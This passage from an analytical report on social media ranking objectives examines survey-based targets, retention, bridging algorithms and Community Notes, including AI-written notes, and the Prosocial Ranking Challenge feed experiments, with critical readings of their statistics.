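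Most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the list contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore strengthen echo chambers. A person who enjoys seeing opponents insulted can sincerely ask for more of it, so a survey target can accurately measure what users want and still be the wrong target if the aim is a less hostile public debate.

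Changing how ties were broken largely fixed this. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the first simulation ordered them at random. When the researchers instead ordered tied tweets by their hostility towards the other side, least hostile first, the list contained much less hostility and didn't increase people's exposure to their own side. A platform might therefore be able to reduce hostility without overruling its users' stated preferences.

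The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm. A real platform, with more posts to choose from, might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. But it would have to rely on predicted survey answers, so its gains would probably be smaller. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and nobody in the study had time to change what they posted in response to a new ranking.

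### A question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all from Meta, showed users of a large social media platform a video and asked how likely they were to come back for similar posts. They gathered 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey appeared at random whether or not people had skipped the video, so it avoided the gap in Kuaishou's data. Other users were instead asked "Was this video worth your time?" or how well a video matched their interests.

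The team then predicted whether each person would come back the next day, using their recent activity, the content they saw and their demographics. They added the survey answers one question at a time to see whether these improved the prediction.

| Answers added | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
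| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning helped, and its answers may not reveal the value of a particular video. Someone who knows they will be on a plane tomorrow may answer "unlikely" whatever they have just watched, and a devoted user may answer "very likely" out of habit. The model accounts for four weeks of past activity, which makes it less likely that such plans or habits explain the result but doesn't rule it out. The test also compares people with each other, whereas a ranking has to compare videos for the same person.

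To use the answers in ranking, the team trained a simple model to predict them for all users. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the new score is

$$\text{score}' = \begin{cases} \text{score} + \alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ \text{score} - \beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38 \\ \text{score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the boost and the demotion. A video gains nothing by moving from 0.80 to 0.95, so the boost is bounded in the same way as a diversity quota, which limits the reward for gaming it. The team chose the cut-offs so that about 80% of boosted videos, and about 60% of demoted ones, would deserve it according to the survey. Roughly four in ten demotions would therefore be mistakes.

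Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers overlapped little with likes, comments and other engagement. But the model that predicts the answers uses engagement predictions among its inputs, as Meta's interest model does, so its predictions may overlap with engagement much more than the answers do.

In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. That is about one extra session in 3,300. Reported content fell by 1.36%, negative feedback by 1.5% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. (The paper calls all these changes percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so they are probably percentage changes.) The survey model therefore seems more useful for removing videos people don't want than for bringing people back. The reported results don't include new survey answers, so they don't directly show whether users became more likely to say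 they would return.

### Is retention still a non-engagement target?

Retention isn't engagement in the strict sense, because returning to a service is not an action on a particular item. Optimising for it can also correct some of the faults of engagement. Judging by Facebook's long holdout experiment, a company that optimised for two-year retention would have had reason to keep its clickbait filter.

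But retention measures a benefit to the company, and is only an indirect measure of how much users benefit. People return to services out of habit or because their friends are there, and somebody who quickly finds the advice they need may have no reason to come back. In the abstract of a 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues described capturing "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published abstract refers more narrowly to whether a recommendation supports future return, and they acknowledge in the paper that the results don't establish longer-run value to users.

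Choosing between survey questions is a form of optimisation. "Worth your time" is closer to what users value than "Will you return?", but it did not improve predictions of next-day return. If a company tries twenty wordings and keeps the one that best predicts retention, it is optimising for retention, even though the signal it uses is not engagement. That company would have no reason to keep a question that revealed regret among loyal users.

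Companies can also choose survey questions for reasons other than learning what users value. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can look for an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Outsiders therefore need to know how a platform chose its question as well as what it asked.

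The link between surveys and retention is uncertain. Yu and colleagues report a strong correlation at TikTok between the share of people who say they like videos and the number of daily users. At several platforms in the workshop, survey models also correlated with long-term retention, but other platforms had surveys that didn't, and the participants knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

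A more independent check would be to ask people how satisfied they are with the service or with their lives, but ranking changes rarely have a detectable effect on the answers. In 2018 Facebook compared its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a holdout. The number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%, while a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. These measures are too insensitive to decide most launches, so a company can easily default to retention.

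Pinterest has tried to optimise for return visits without a survey. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) added a prediction of whether someone would save a pin and later look at it again, and weighted it 1.27 times as heavily as an ordinary save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, active users rose by about 0.1% and total time spent by 0.39%.

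Under this report's definitions, a revisit is still a form of engagement because it is an action on an item. It is a slower form, but often not by much. In the training data, a pin counts as revisited if the user clicks on it within a week or scrolls past it in their own collection on the same day. The same-day views were nearly three times as common as the clicks, so most of the examples may reflect little more than a glance.

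In the test, saves rose most for topics such as beauty and architecture, which people revisit often, and tended to fall for finance and health. People often save health pins but seldom return to them, perhaps because they have already followed the advice. Jiang and colleagues caution that early revisits may not make people more active, since active people return sooner anyway. The most active users supply most of the data, so the target represents occasional users less well.

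### Requests in users' own words

Platforms can also let people say what they want without waiting for a survey. Most offer controls such as "see less like this", but at most of the platforms at the workshop, only a few per cent of users used them. Even these sparse signals can help. When Facebook used clicks on the "X" that dismisses a post to predict dislikes, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

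*Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, can make written requests, such as more basketball news or less politics, and have their feed adjusted for up to a week. A language model turns each request into labels to include or exclude. For example, "More women's basketball analysis, but fewer score spoilers" becomes a search for posts labelled "women's basketball" and "analysis" but not "score spoilers". Another language model can then check whether the posts fit the request.

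In a blind audit, human raters agreed that 84 of the 89 posts this checker had marked relevant were relevant (94.4%), and they rated the other five partly relevant. The checker is deliberately strict and passed fewer than half of the audited posts that people thought relevant. Any two raters gave the same label only 68% of the time before a final rating settled most disputes.

People used Threads between 4.15% and 8.61% more in the week after making a request than in the week before. There was no control group, so use may have risen because people write requests when they are becoming more interested in the app. Wang and colleagues recommend a randomised test of whether people get what they asked for, but haven't yet run one.

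A written request has an advantage over engagement because it reduces the need to guess what someone wants from their behaviour. But the system still has to recognise which posts match the request, so producers can game its labels as they could game a viewpoint classifier. Requests can also conflict with public aims, such as exposing people to different political views. Someone who asks for less politics and gets it will probably see fewer of those views.

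## Does ranking by approval across political groups hold up?

A recommender that optimises for survey responses can reward insults, because some people sincerely want to see their opponents attacked. *Bridging-based ranking* removes that reward by favouring items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the aim as greater "mutual understanding and trust across divides".

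The usual proxy for this aim is *diverse approval*, which is high when opposed groups both like an item. An item can have majority support without diverse approval if one group is much larger than the other. Diverse approval doesn't require anyone to change their mind, since a conservative can find a liberal's post fair and still disagree with it.

The simplest formula is *max-min agreement*, which scores each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other approve, the score is 10%. It is one of two bridging methods in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

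### How Community Notes scores a note

The longest-running large use of bridging is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well with raters who have different viewpoints. The system ranks notes rather than the posts in a feed, so its record is only indirect evidence about bridging in a recommender.

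Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model, which predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general mean, $i_u$ is higher for generous raters, and $i_n$ is the note's approval that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ represent viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two match. The model learns these factors from patterns in the ratings, without data on which party a rater supports. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the factors align closely with political ideology. X shows a note if $i_n$ reaches about 0.40.

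Suppose 80 raters belong to one side and 20 to the other.

| | Approval, side of 80 | Approval, side of 20 | Simple vote | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |

A simple vote prefers note A. To find the note terms, let the two sides have rater factors of 1 and −1, and leave out the mean and the rater terms. For note A, $i_n + f_n = 0.9$ and $i_n - f_n = 0.1$, so $i_n$ is 0.5 and $f_n$ is 0.4. For note B, $i_n$ is 0.6 and $f_n$ is zero, so the model prefers B. The larger side's numbers give it no advantage. (Both notes pass 0.40 here only because the example leaves out the general mean, which would absorb some of the approval.)

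If only one side has voted, and 20 raters with a factor of 1 all approve of a note, any $i_n$ and $f_n$ that add up to 1 would fit their ratings. The model's penalty on large values then determines which combination is used. In the 2022 version, the penalty on $i_n$ was five times as heavy as the penalty on $f_n$. The total penalty is smallest when $i_n$ is about 0.17 and $f_n$ is about 0.83, so the note stays hidden. With equal penalties, it would have scored 0.5.

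X has since added separate models for newer regions and certain topics, and it now limits how partisan a note's factor can be. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), each model still represents viewpoint with a single number. A model can therefore bridge only one divide at a time, usually the one between left and right.

### Approval given and approval predicted

A feed has to rank a post before most people have seen it. Unlike Community Notes, which can wait for votes, it would usually have to predict whether both sides will approve, much as survey-based rankings predict answers. That prediction adds a second proxy. If a classifier or language model learns that polite posts tend to win approval, it will promote a polite post that one side finds insulting. Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish observed signals from predicted ones, and a platform that claims to do bridging should state which it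 uses.

Some evidence about feeds comes from an internal Facebook study of comments in 2020. It found that content that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality than content that engaged a politically uniform one. Signs of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more respectful, helpful language. Cunningham and colleagues add that people from several platforms had seen the same pattern.

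However, Facebook measured diverse engagement rather than approval, and a comment that angers both sides can also draw replies from both. The finding is a good reason to try the signal, but writers had probably not yet begun tailoring their comments to it, so the signal may become less reliable once they do.

### Are the notes accurate, and do they arrive in time?

Community Notes is a better test of drift, because X has publicly selected notes by this kind of score for years while writers and raters adapted. Early results were good. In a survey experiment in December 2021, Twitter users who saw a note chosen by this score were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than users who saw no note. Notes chosen by a simple supermajority (at least 84% of votes in favour) reduced agreement by 22%.

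Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, had used that survey to choose between algorithms. When they tested the winner on new notes in April 2022, the reduction was smaller, at 26%. Some of the drop may be the regressional form of Goodhart's law, since the best performer in one test has usually also been lucky, but the tweets were different too. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans. That gap was still narrower than under the supermajority rule.

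Accuracy is the most important independent check, because raters vote on helpfulness and could agree on something false. Allen and colleagues (2024) studied notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% entirely accurate. This is strong evidence on a contested subject, but it covers only one topic.

Notes also slow the spread of posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another that put the average reduction in spread at 62%. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, but outside researchers did much of this research.

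Delay is a bigger problem. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that the median note that reached a verdict took about six hours to do so. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts by then, a 46% cut in the rest lowers the total by only 9%. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) reports that a May 2026 study of 237,180 posts and their reposts concluded that notes often come too late to affect the most viral stage. Musk, X's owner, has promised that X will message anyone who interacted with a post that later receives a note. This could correct some readers' beliefs but wouldn't undo the spread.

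Most notes never appear. About 87% don't collect enough agreement to be declared either helpful or unhelpful, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Many notes are poor or duplicate each other, so the low share that appears matters less than which notes are missing.

### When the two sides dispute the facts

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X, one with 4.6 million views, claimed that a conservative candidate had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that dozens of people wrote notes to correct the claim, but none of the notes reached consensus.

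In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, using data on political ideology from 13 countries. They found that the Community Notes algorithm does identify notes with support across parties, and that selecting notes this way leaves too much polarising content without a note.

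Under the formula, a side that dislikes a fact can in effect veto it. Suppose a well-sourced correction wins approval from 95% of one side and 20% of the other. In the simplified model, its note term is 0.575, lower than that of note B, which 40% of *both* sides rejected.

This is mis-specification if the aim is to correct the most harmful falsehoods, because the formula had this property from the start. Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that the system might fail on contentious topics and, at the extreme, work well only on trivial ones. They deliberately accepted some of this risk because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. That was reasonable for a new system that needed both parties' trust, but it is harder to defend where a platform has no other way to correct election rumours.

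### Strategic and coordinated rating

Requiring support from both sides gives the system some protection against manipulation, since a crowd from one side can't easily get its own note shown, though it can more easily block someone else's. If approval starts at 80% on both sides and one side's falls to 30%, the note term drops from 0.80 to 0.55.

X also filters raters. In the 2022 version, a rater's votes counted only if at least 66% of their early ratings had matched the provisional result. Together, the filters removed about half of all raters. This keeps out people who vote at random or in bad faith, but it also penalises honest dissent. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes a similar pressure in the current rules, under which raters who supported a note may receive negative feedback if the system later classifies it as unhelpful. Someone who believes a note is accurate but expects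 it to fail therefore has a reason to vote against it or not vote at all.

If many raters did this, the ratings would measure what people expect others to think. That would be proxy drift, and we couldn't detect it from the published statuses alone. There are signs of other pressures too. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small group of very active raters affects the stability of outcomes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the outlet's investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation inside the programme. These findings show that people are trying to influence the system, but not how many displayed notes are wrong as a result.

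### AI now writes half of the notes on display

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own staff run AI programs that propose notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear. By June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, according to Miller and colleagues. It used only 22% of all ratings, which matters because volunteers' time is scarce.

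Are the AI notes better? The answer depends on the comparison.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes, September 2025 to March 2026: shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street, notes that reached a verdict: judged helpful | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker, one set of posts: shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, one set of posts: judged unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, partly because the AI notes usually came later and so received fewer ratings. The scoring model pulls every note's score towards zero, and this effect is larger for notes with few ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21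 against 0.18.

The paper estimates that AI notes had a rating advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. These estimates suggest a less even pattern than its conclusion that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. The smaller figure may matter more for a system that needs approval from both sides.

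People still cast the final votes, but the process now also uses predictions of their approval. X trained one of the Community Writer's language models on what raters had previously found helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and another deletes published notes after as few as three ratings if it predicts failure. Before these steps, a model selects which posts are worth a note. In the largest pool of posts, this selection removed about a quarter of the posts on which a human's note succeeded. Selecting posts this way saves a great deal of effort, but it probably also steers the program away from disputes where agreement is unlikely.

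X's limits on AI writers push in the same direction. To calculate a writer's *hit rate*, X subtracts the number of its notes that raters found unhelpful from the number they found helpful, then divides the result by the number of its notes with enough ratings to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. DiResta, who built a bot to correct election rumours, found that it also had to write about health to keep up its output. Its notes on innocuous subjects such as the causes of body odour did well, but those on the safety of COVID vaccines got a hostile reception.

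This is drift in the choice of topics. Each note on body odour may be accurate and helpful, but a writer that tries to raise its hit rate will produce more of them and fewer on elections. Setting a separate quota for contentious subjects, or measuring the hit rate against other notes on the same subject, would weaken that incentive.

It is less clear whether accuracy has drifted. The 97% figure predates the AI writers, and a program trained to win approval could learn to sound neutral and well sourced without being accurate. To find out, professional fact-checkers would need to examine a random sample of recent AI notes, including ones that people on both sides liked.

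### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Other companies have copied the idea. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with notes that use X's open-source algorithm, according to *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025). TikTok and YouTube have similar systems.

Meta said in September 2025 that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes and that it had published 6% of them, according to a public comment on the Oversight Board's website (Oversight Board, 2025). That is about 900 notes across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Neither Meta nor TikTok releases the data that X does, so outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished notes were mostly weak or mostly contentious.

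The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content, has advised caution about expanding the system abroad because bridging relies on diverse, independent contributors who act in good faith. In a country where an organised network can supply raters who pose as opponents, their agreement would be worthless as evidence.

### Bridging feeds in the laboratory

Two sets of experiments have tested bridging on feeds instead of notes. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a 2026 study by Jason Burton and colleagues. In the study, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after seeing feeds of three posts.

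The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts:

- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides (bridging)
- by how much a post was expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs ("intelligence")

Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. The intelligence feed made their factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement ranking did. Feeds of posts chosen by approval from the reader's own side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet people rated them as more insightful. Optimising for survey ratings could therefore have selected the worst of the five feeds.

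The study used approval that people had actually given, so it didn't have to predict approval. But its feeds had only three posts, and ranking purely by approval from one's own side is cruder than what platforms do. Agreement and accuracy also improved in different feeds, which is a good reason not to treat consensus as a sign of truth.

The other experiments tested how ranking affects what people learn about each other. In four studies with 7,295 participants, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* used a simulated social network to compare ways of ranking political posts. Engagement ranking favoured moral and emotional posts that suited the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which helped explain why they intended to write more of them.

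A bridging feed reduced these posts, but participants then underestimated how common some of them were. This is a serious flaw if the aim is mutual understanding, because people can't understand their opponents if the feed hides how strongly those opponents feel. Underestimating may still be better than overestimating, since people who think outrage is rare have less reason to join in. Neither project gave writers time to adapt. Longer tests on real platforms, including the bridging entries in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, are better suited to showing whether attitudes change.

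### Does bridging reward blandness or bury minority claims?

If 90% of each side approves of a puppy video and 60% of each side approves of a fair explanation of a tax plan, any formula based on diverse approval will rank the puppy video first. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this problem and also expect "bridging-bait", content made to win approval from both sides without improving anything.

They reply that diverse approval should be one signal among several. A platform could also compare political posts only with other political posts, so that a post about a puppy no longer competes with one about a tax plan. This addresses that problem well, but the safest political statements would still have an advantage. A call for better schools will usually rank above a specific proposal to pay for them. Bridging is supposed to make room for productive conflict, but a formula that counts only approval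 doesn't distinguish a useful argument from a divisive one if half the audience dislikes both.

Bridging can protect a smaller side from a larger one, as in the opening example, where 20 raters had as much influence as 80. The objection about minorities is therefore partly mistaken. But bridging protects minorities only along the divide that the model has learned. Suppose 5% of the people on each side belong to a small religious group, and a note repeats a falsehood about that group. If everyone else approves, the note term is 0.95. Ovadya and Thorburn give a similar case, in which some people on the left and right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and conclude that bridging may need further constraints. An accuracy check would catch the false note, but it wouldn't help a minority whose complaint is true but unwelcome to both sides.

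A platform that judges bridging only by how warmly the parties feel about each other could count a harmful intervention as an improvement. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an experiment in which one intervention reduced dislike between the parties but increased support for partisan violence.

How much these faults matter depends on what happens to items that score poorly. When Community Notes rejects an accurate note, the original post stays up without a correction, and anyone can still reply to it. If a feed used the same formula to rank posts, an accurate but unpopular claim would rank low, and few people would see it and be able to reply. A platform using bridging in its feed would be wise to give it a modest weight and to exempt reporting on disputed facts from any penalty for low approval.

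## What happened when researchers replaced the ranking on live platforms?

The laboratory tests of bridging used simulated networks or feeds of three posts, so they couldn't show what a new ranking does to people's own feeds over weeks or months. Several teams have since changed feeds that people use every day, some by working with a platform and others by using *browser extensions*, small programs that rearrange a web page before the user sees it. An extension lets outsiders test a ranking without the company's permission, but only on computers and only with people who agree to install it.

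In an early experiment of this kind, during the 2020 American election, Facebook showed some users less from sources that shared their politics. Academics working with the company found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, just as they found none from Meta's chronological feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, suggest that such changes are too diffuse. A like-minded source may post holiday photos as well as attacks on the other party, and a rule about sources reduces both, so the 2024 study targeted the attacks.

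### A week with less hostility on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 American X users install an extension that passed their For You feeds through a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment.

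After three days without changes, the researchers altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, they moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, they added hostile posts that suited the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated the other party on a *feeling thermometer* from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

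People who saw less hostility rated their opponents 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two changes had opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Seeing less hostility also reduced the anger people reported while scrolling by 5 points out of 100, though it made no clear difference to how they remembered the week.

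Beckwith writes that "even small changes in exposure" can influence feelings, in a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which published the final paper in *Science* in 2025. That fits the 23% increase, but removing nine-tenths of a category is not a small change. Piccardi and colleagues describe the effects as equal to about three years of rising animosity in the United States, but they surveyed people the day after the study ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

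The experiment is less informative about engagement because it was too small to show whether the differences it measured were real. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effects and think any real effect would be small. But people who saw less hostility reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. If those differences were real, reposts would have fallen by more than a third and likes by about a sixth, which any platform would consider a heavy loss.

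### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used an extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives had won a competition judged by academics, and the organisers chose the other two.

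- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with a constructive tone, for example those showing compassion or curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved down posts with features such as insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defy party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
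- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, up to 15% of the feed.

The two rankings called "bridging" scored tone rather than approval from both sides. Only Diverse Approval was bridging in the sense this report uses, and it relied on predicted approval.

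The formula for the version that also demoted toxic posts was

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

where $B$ is the average of six constructive features, $P$ the average for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and $T$ the average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose a moving story about a neighbour who lost his job ends by blaming immigrants, and scores 0.6 on $B$, 0.6 on $P$ and 0.2 on $T$. Its total is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A polite answer to a question, with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, gets 0.35 and ranks higher. Uprank Bridging, which uses only $B$, would put the story first.

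The table shows each ranking's effects compared with the control group. The survey results are in standard deviations and the times in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
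| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarisation index combines thermometer ratings of both parties with how comfortable people would be having friends from each. A fall of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person without one 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

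On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of their opponents averaged about 40 degrees, and the new rankings narrowed it by 1.5. This change just misses significance at the 5% level, with a plausible range from a 3.0-degree fall to a 0.1-degree rise. It isn't directly comparable to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, though Stray and colleagues consider the two similar. The 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards opponents, whereas the gap can also narrow because people cool towards their own party. People in the Challenge seem to have warmed towards their opponents about as much as they cooled towards their own party, so their warmth towards opponents may have risen by only about 0.7 degrees.

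Two rankings reduced polarisation significantly on their own: Add News and the version of Uprank Bridging that demoted toxic posts. The two versions of Uprank Bridging didn't differ significantly from each other, so these results don't show that demoting toxic posts matters more than promoting constructive ones.

Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. This is disappointing for bridging, but it is weak evidence against the idea, and we can infer little from it about feeds that use votes from both sides. The plausible range includes a fall of 0.046, as large as the best result in the table. The team hadn't systematically checked the language model's predictions against real approval, and it changed the ranking's settings several times during the experiment, for example by adding news sources with a wider range of political leanings.

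### Did people use the platforms less?

Stray and colleagues put "without Sacrificing Engagement" in their subtitle, and their most striking evidence for it is the rise in time spent on X. If people spend more time on X with a ranking designed to reduce polarisation, then X's own ranking is off the Pareto frontier, meaning the company could increase engagement and reduce polarisation at the same time.

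The pooled time figures look like a mistake. They are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they match, to within a thousandth of a minute, the separate results for the two Uprank Bridging versions combined. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The pattern is the same as in the pooled figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

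The other problem is that the public registration of the study's plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), specified active time "summed across all three treated platforms" and treated differences between platforms as a follow-up question. Total active time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which is not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the new rankings changed total use.

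Still, a platform could probably tolerate losses of this size. Four of the five rankings either increased time on X or had no significant effect on it, and the estimates for all four pointed towards lower polarisation. The fifth, Diverse Approval, cut active time on X by about a sixth.

The rankings also slightly lowered scores on an index of people's experience, which is based on whether users said that in the past two weeks they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something bad for the world or been affected negatively. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. This may be because both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, news can be upsetting, and people may dislike having their assumptions challenged.

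Add News therefore had both the largest estimated fall in polarisation and the largest fall in user experience. A company would keep or drop it depending on whether the company judged launches by polarisation or by users' reported experience.

### More news, but no more knowledge

Add News was the only ranking designed mainly to increase people's knowledge of current events, and it failed to do so. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.089 standard deviations. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but the range of plausible values rules out an improvement of more than about 0.04.

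The knowledge test may partly explain this result. In each survey, participants saw five headlines about major political events and had to say which were real. During a presidential election, most people would have heard about such events anyway. Someone could also have learned a lot from the added articles about housing or health policy without doing better on this test.

The way the system chose articles may also have limited their value. The researchers drew a quarter of the posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. The system then picked the articles most similar to what each user had already seen, without trying to preserve that balance, so a user with a one-sided feed could have received one-sided news.

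The five rankings together also lowered knowledge by 0.147 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats. The result is statistically significant, but it is one of many subgroup comparisons and may be due to chance. A designer who wants to inform the public should still test for such a loss before launching a similar feed.

### Ten outcomes and many missing answers

The registered plan listed ten main outcomes. The new rankings had no significant effect on mental well-being, support for political violence, beliefs about opponents' support for violence, empathy with opponents, news knowledge or negative emotions. Stray and colleagues combined two outcomes about experiences on the platforms into one index and dropped another, the rate at which people engaged with posts, because of a software fault. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point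 scale.

Testing many outcomes makes chance findings more likely. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result below the 5% significance threshold. The simplest correction for ten tests lowers the threshold to 0.5%. The fall in user experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of roughly 2%, would not. The study's evidence that the rankings worsened people's experience is therefore stronger than its evidence that they reduced polarisation.

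Reducing polarisation was the main aim of four of the rankings, and all five estimates point the same way, which both support the polarisation result. The agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because each ranking was compared with the same control group. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the estimate shrank to −0.015 and was no longer significant. The benefit may therefore come mostly from X users, though the smaller sample leaves this uncertain.

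Of about 17,000 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. The team had hoped for up to 12,000. People with the new rankings were no more likely to stop answering than people in the control group, so the comparison between the groups is probably fair. But people who stay for months may be unusually patient or fond of their feeds, so the results may not hold for all of a platform's users.

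The extension also worked only on computers. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and their phones kept the usual rankings. The researchers recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes of use a day on the three platforms combined. A ranking that also covered phones might have a larger effect, as Stray and colleagues expect, but it might also worsen the user experience further.

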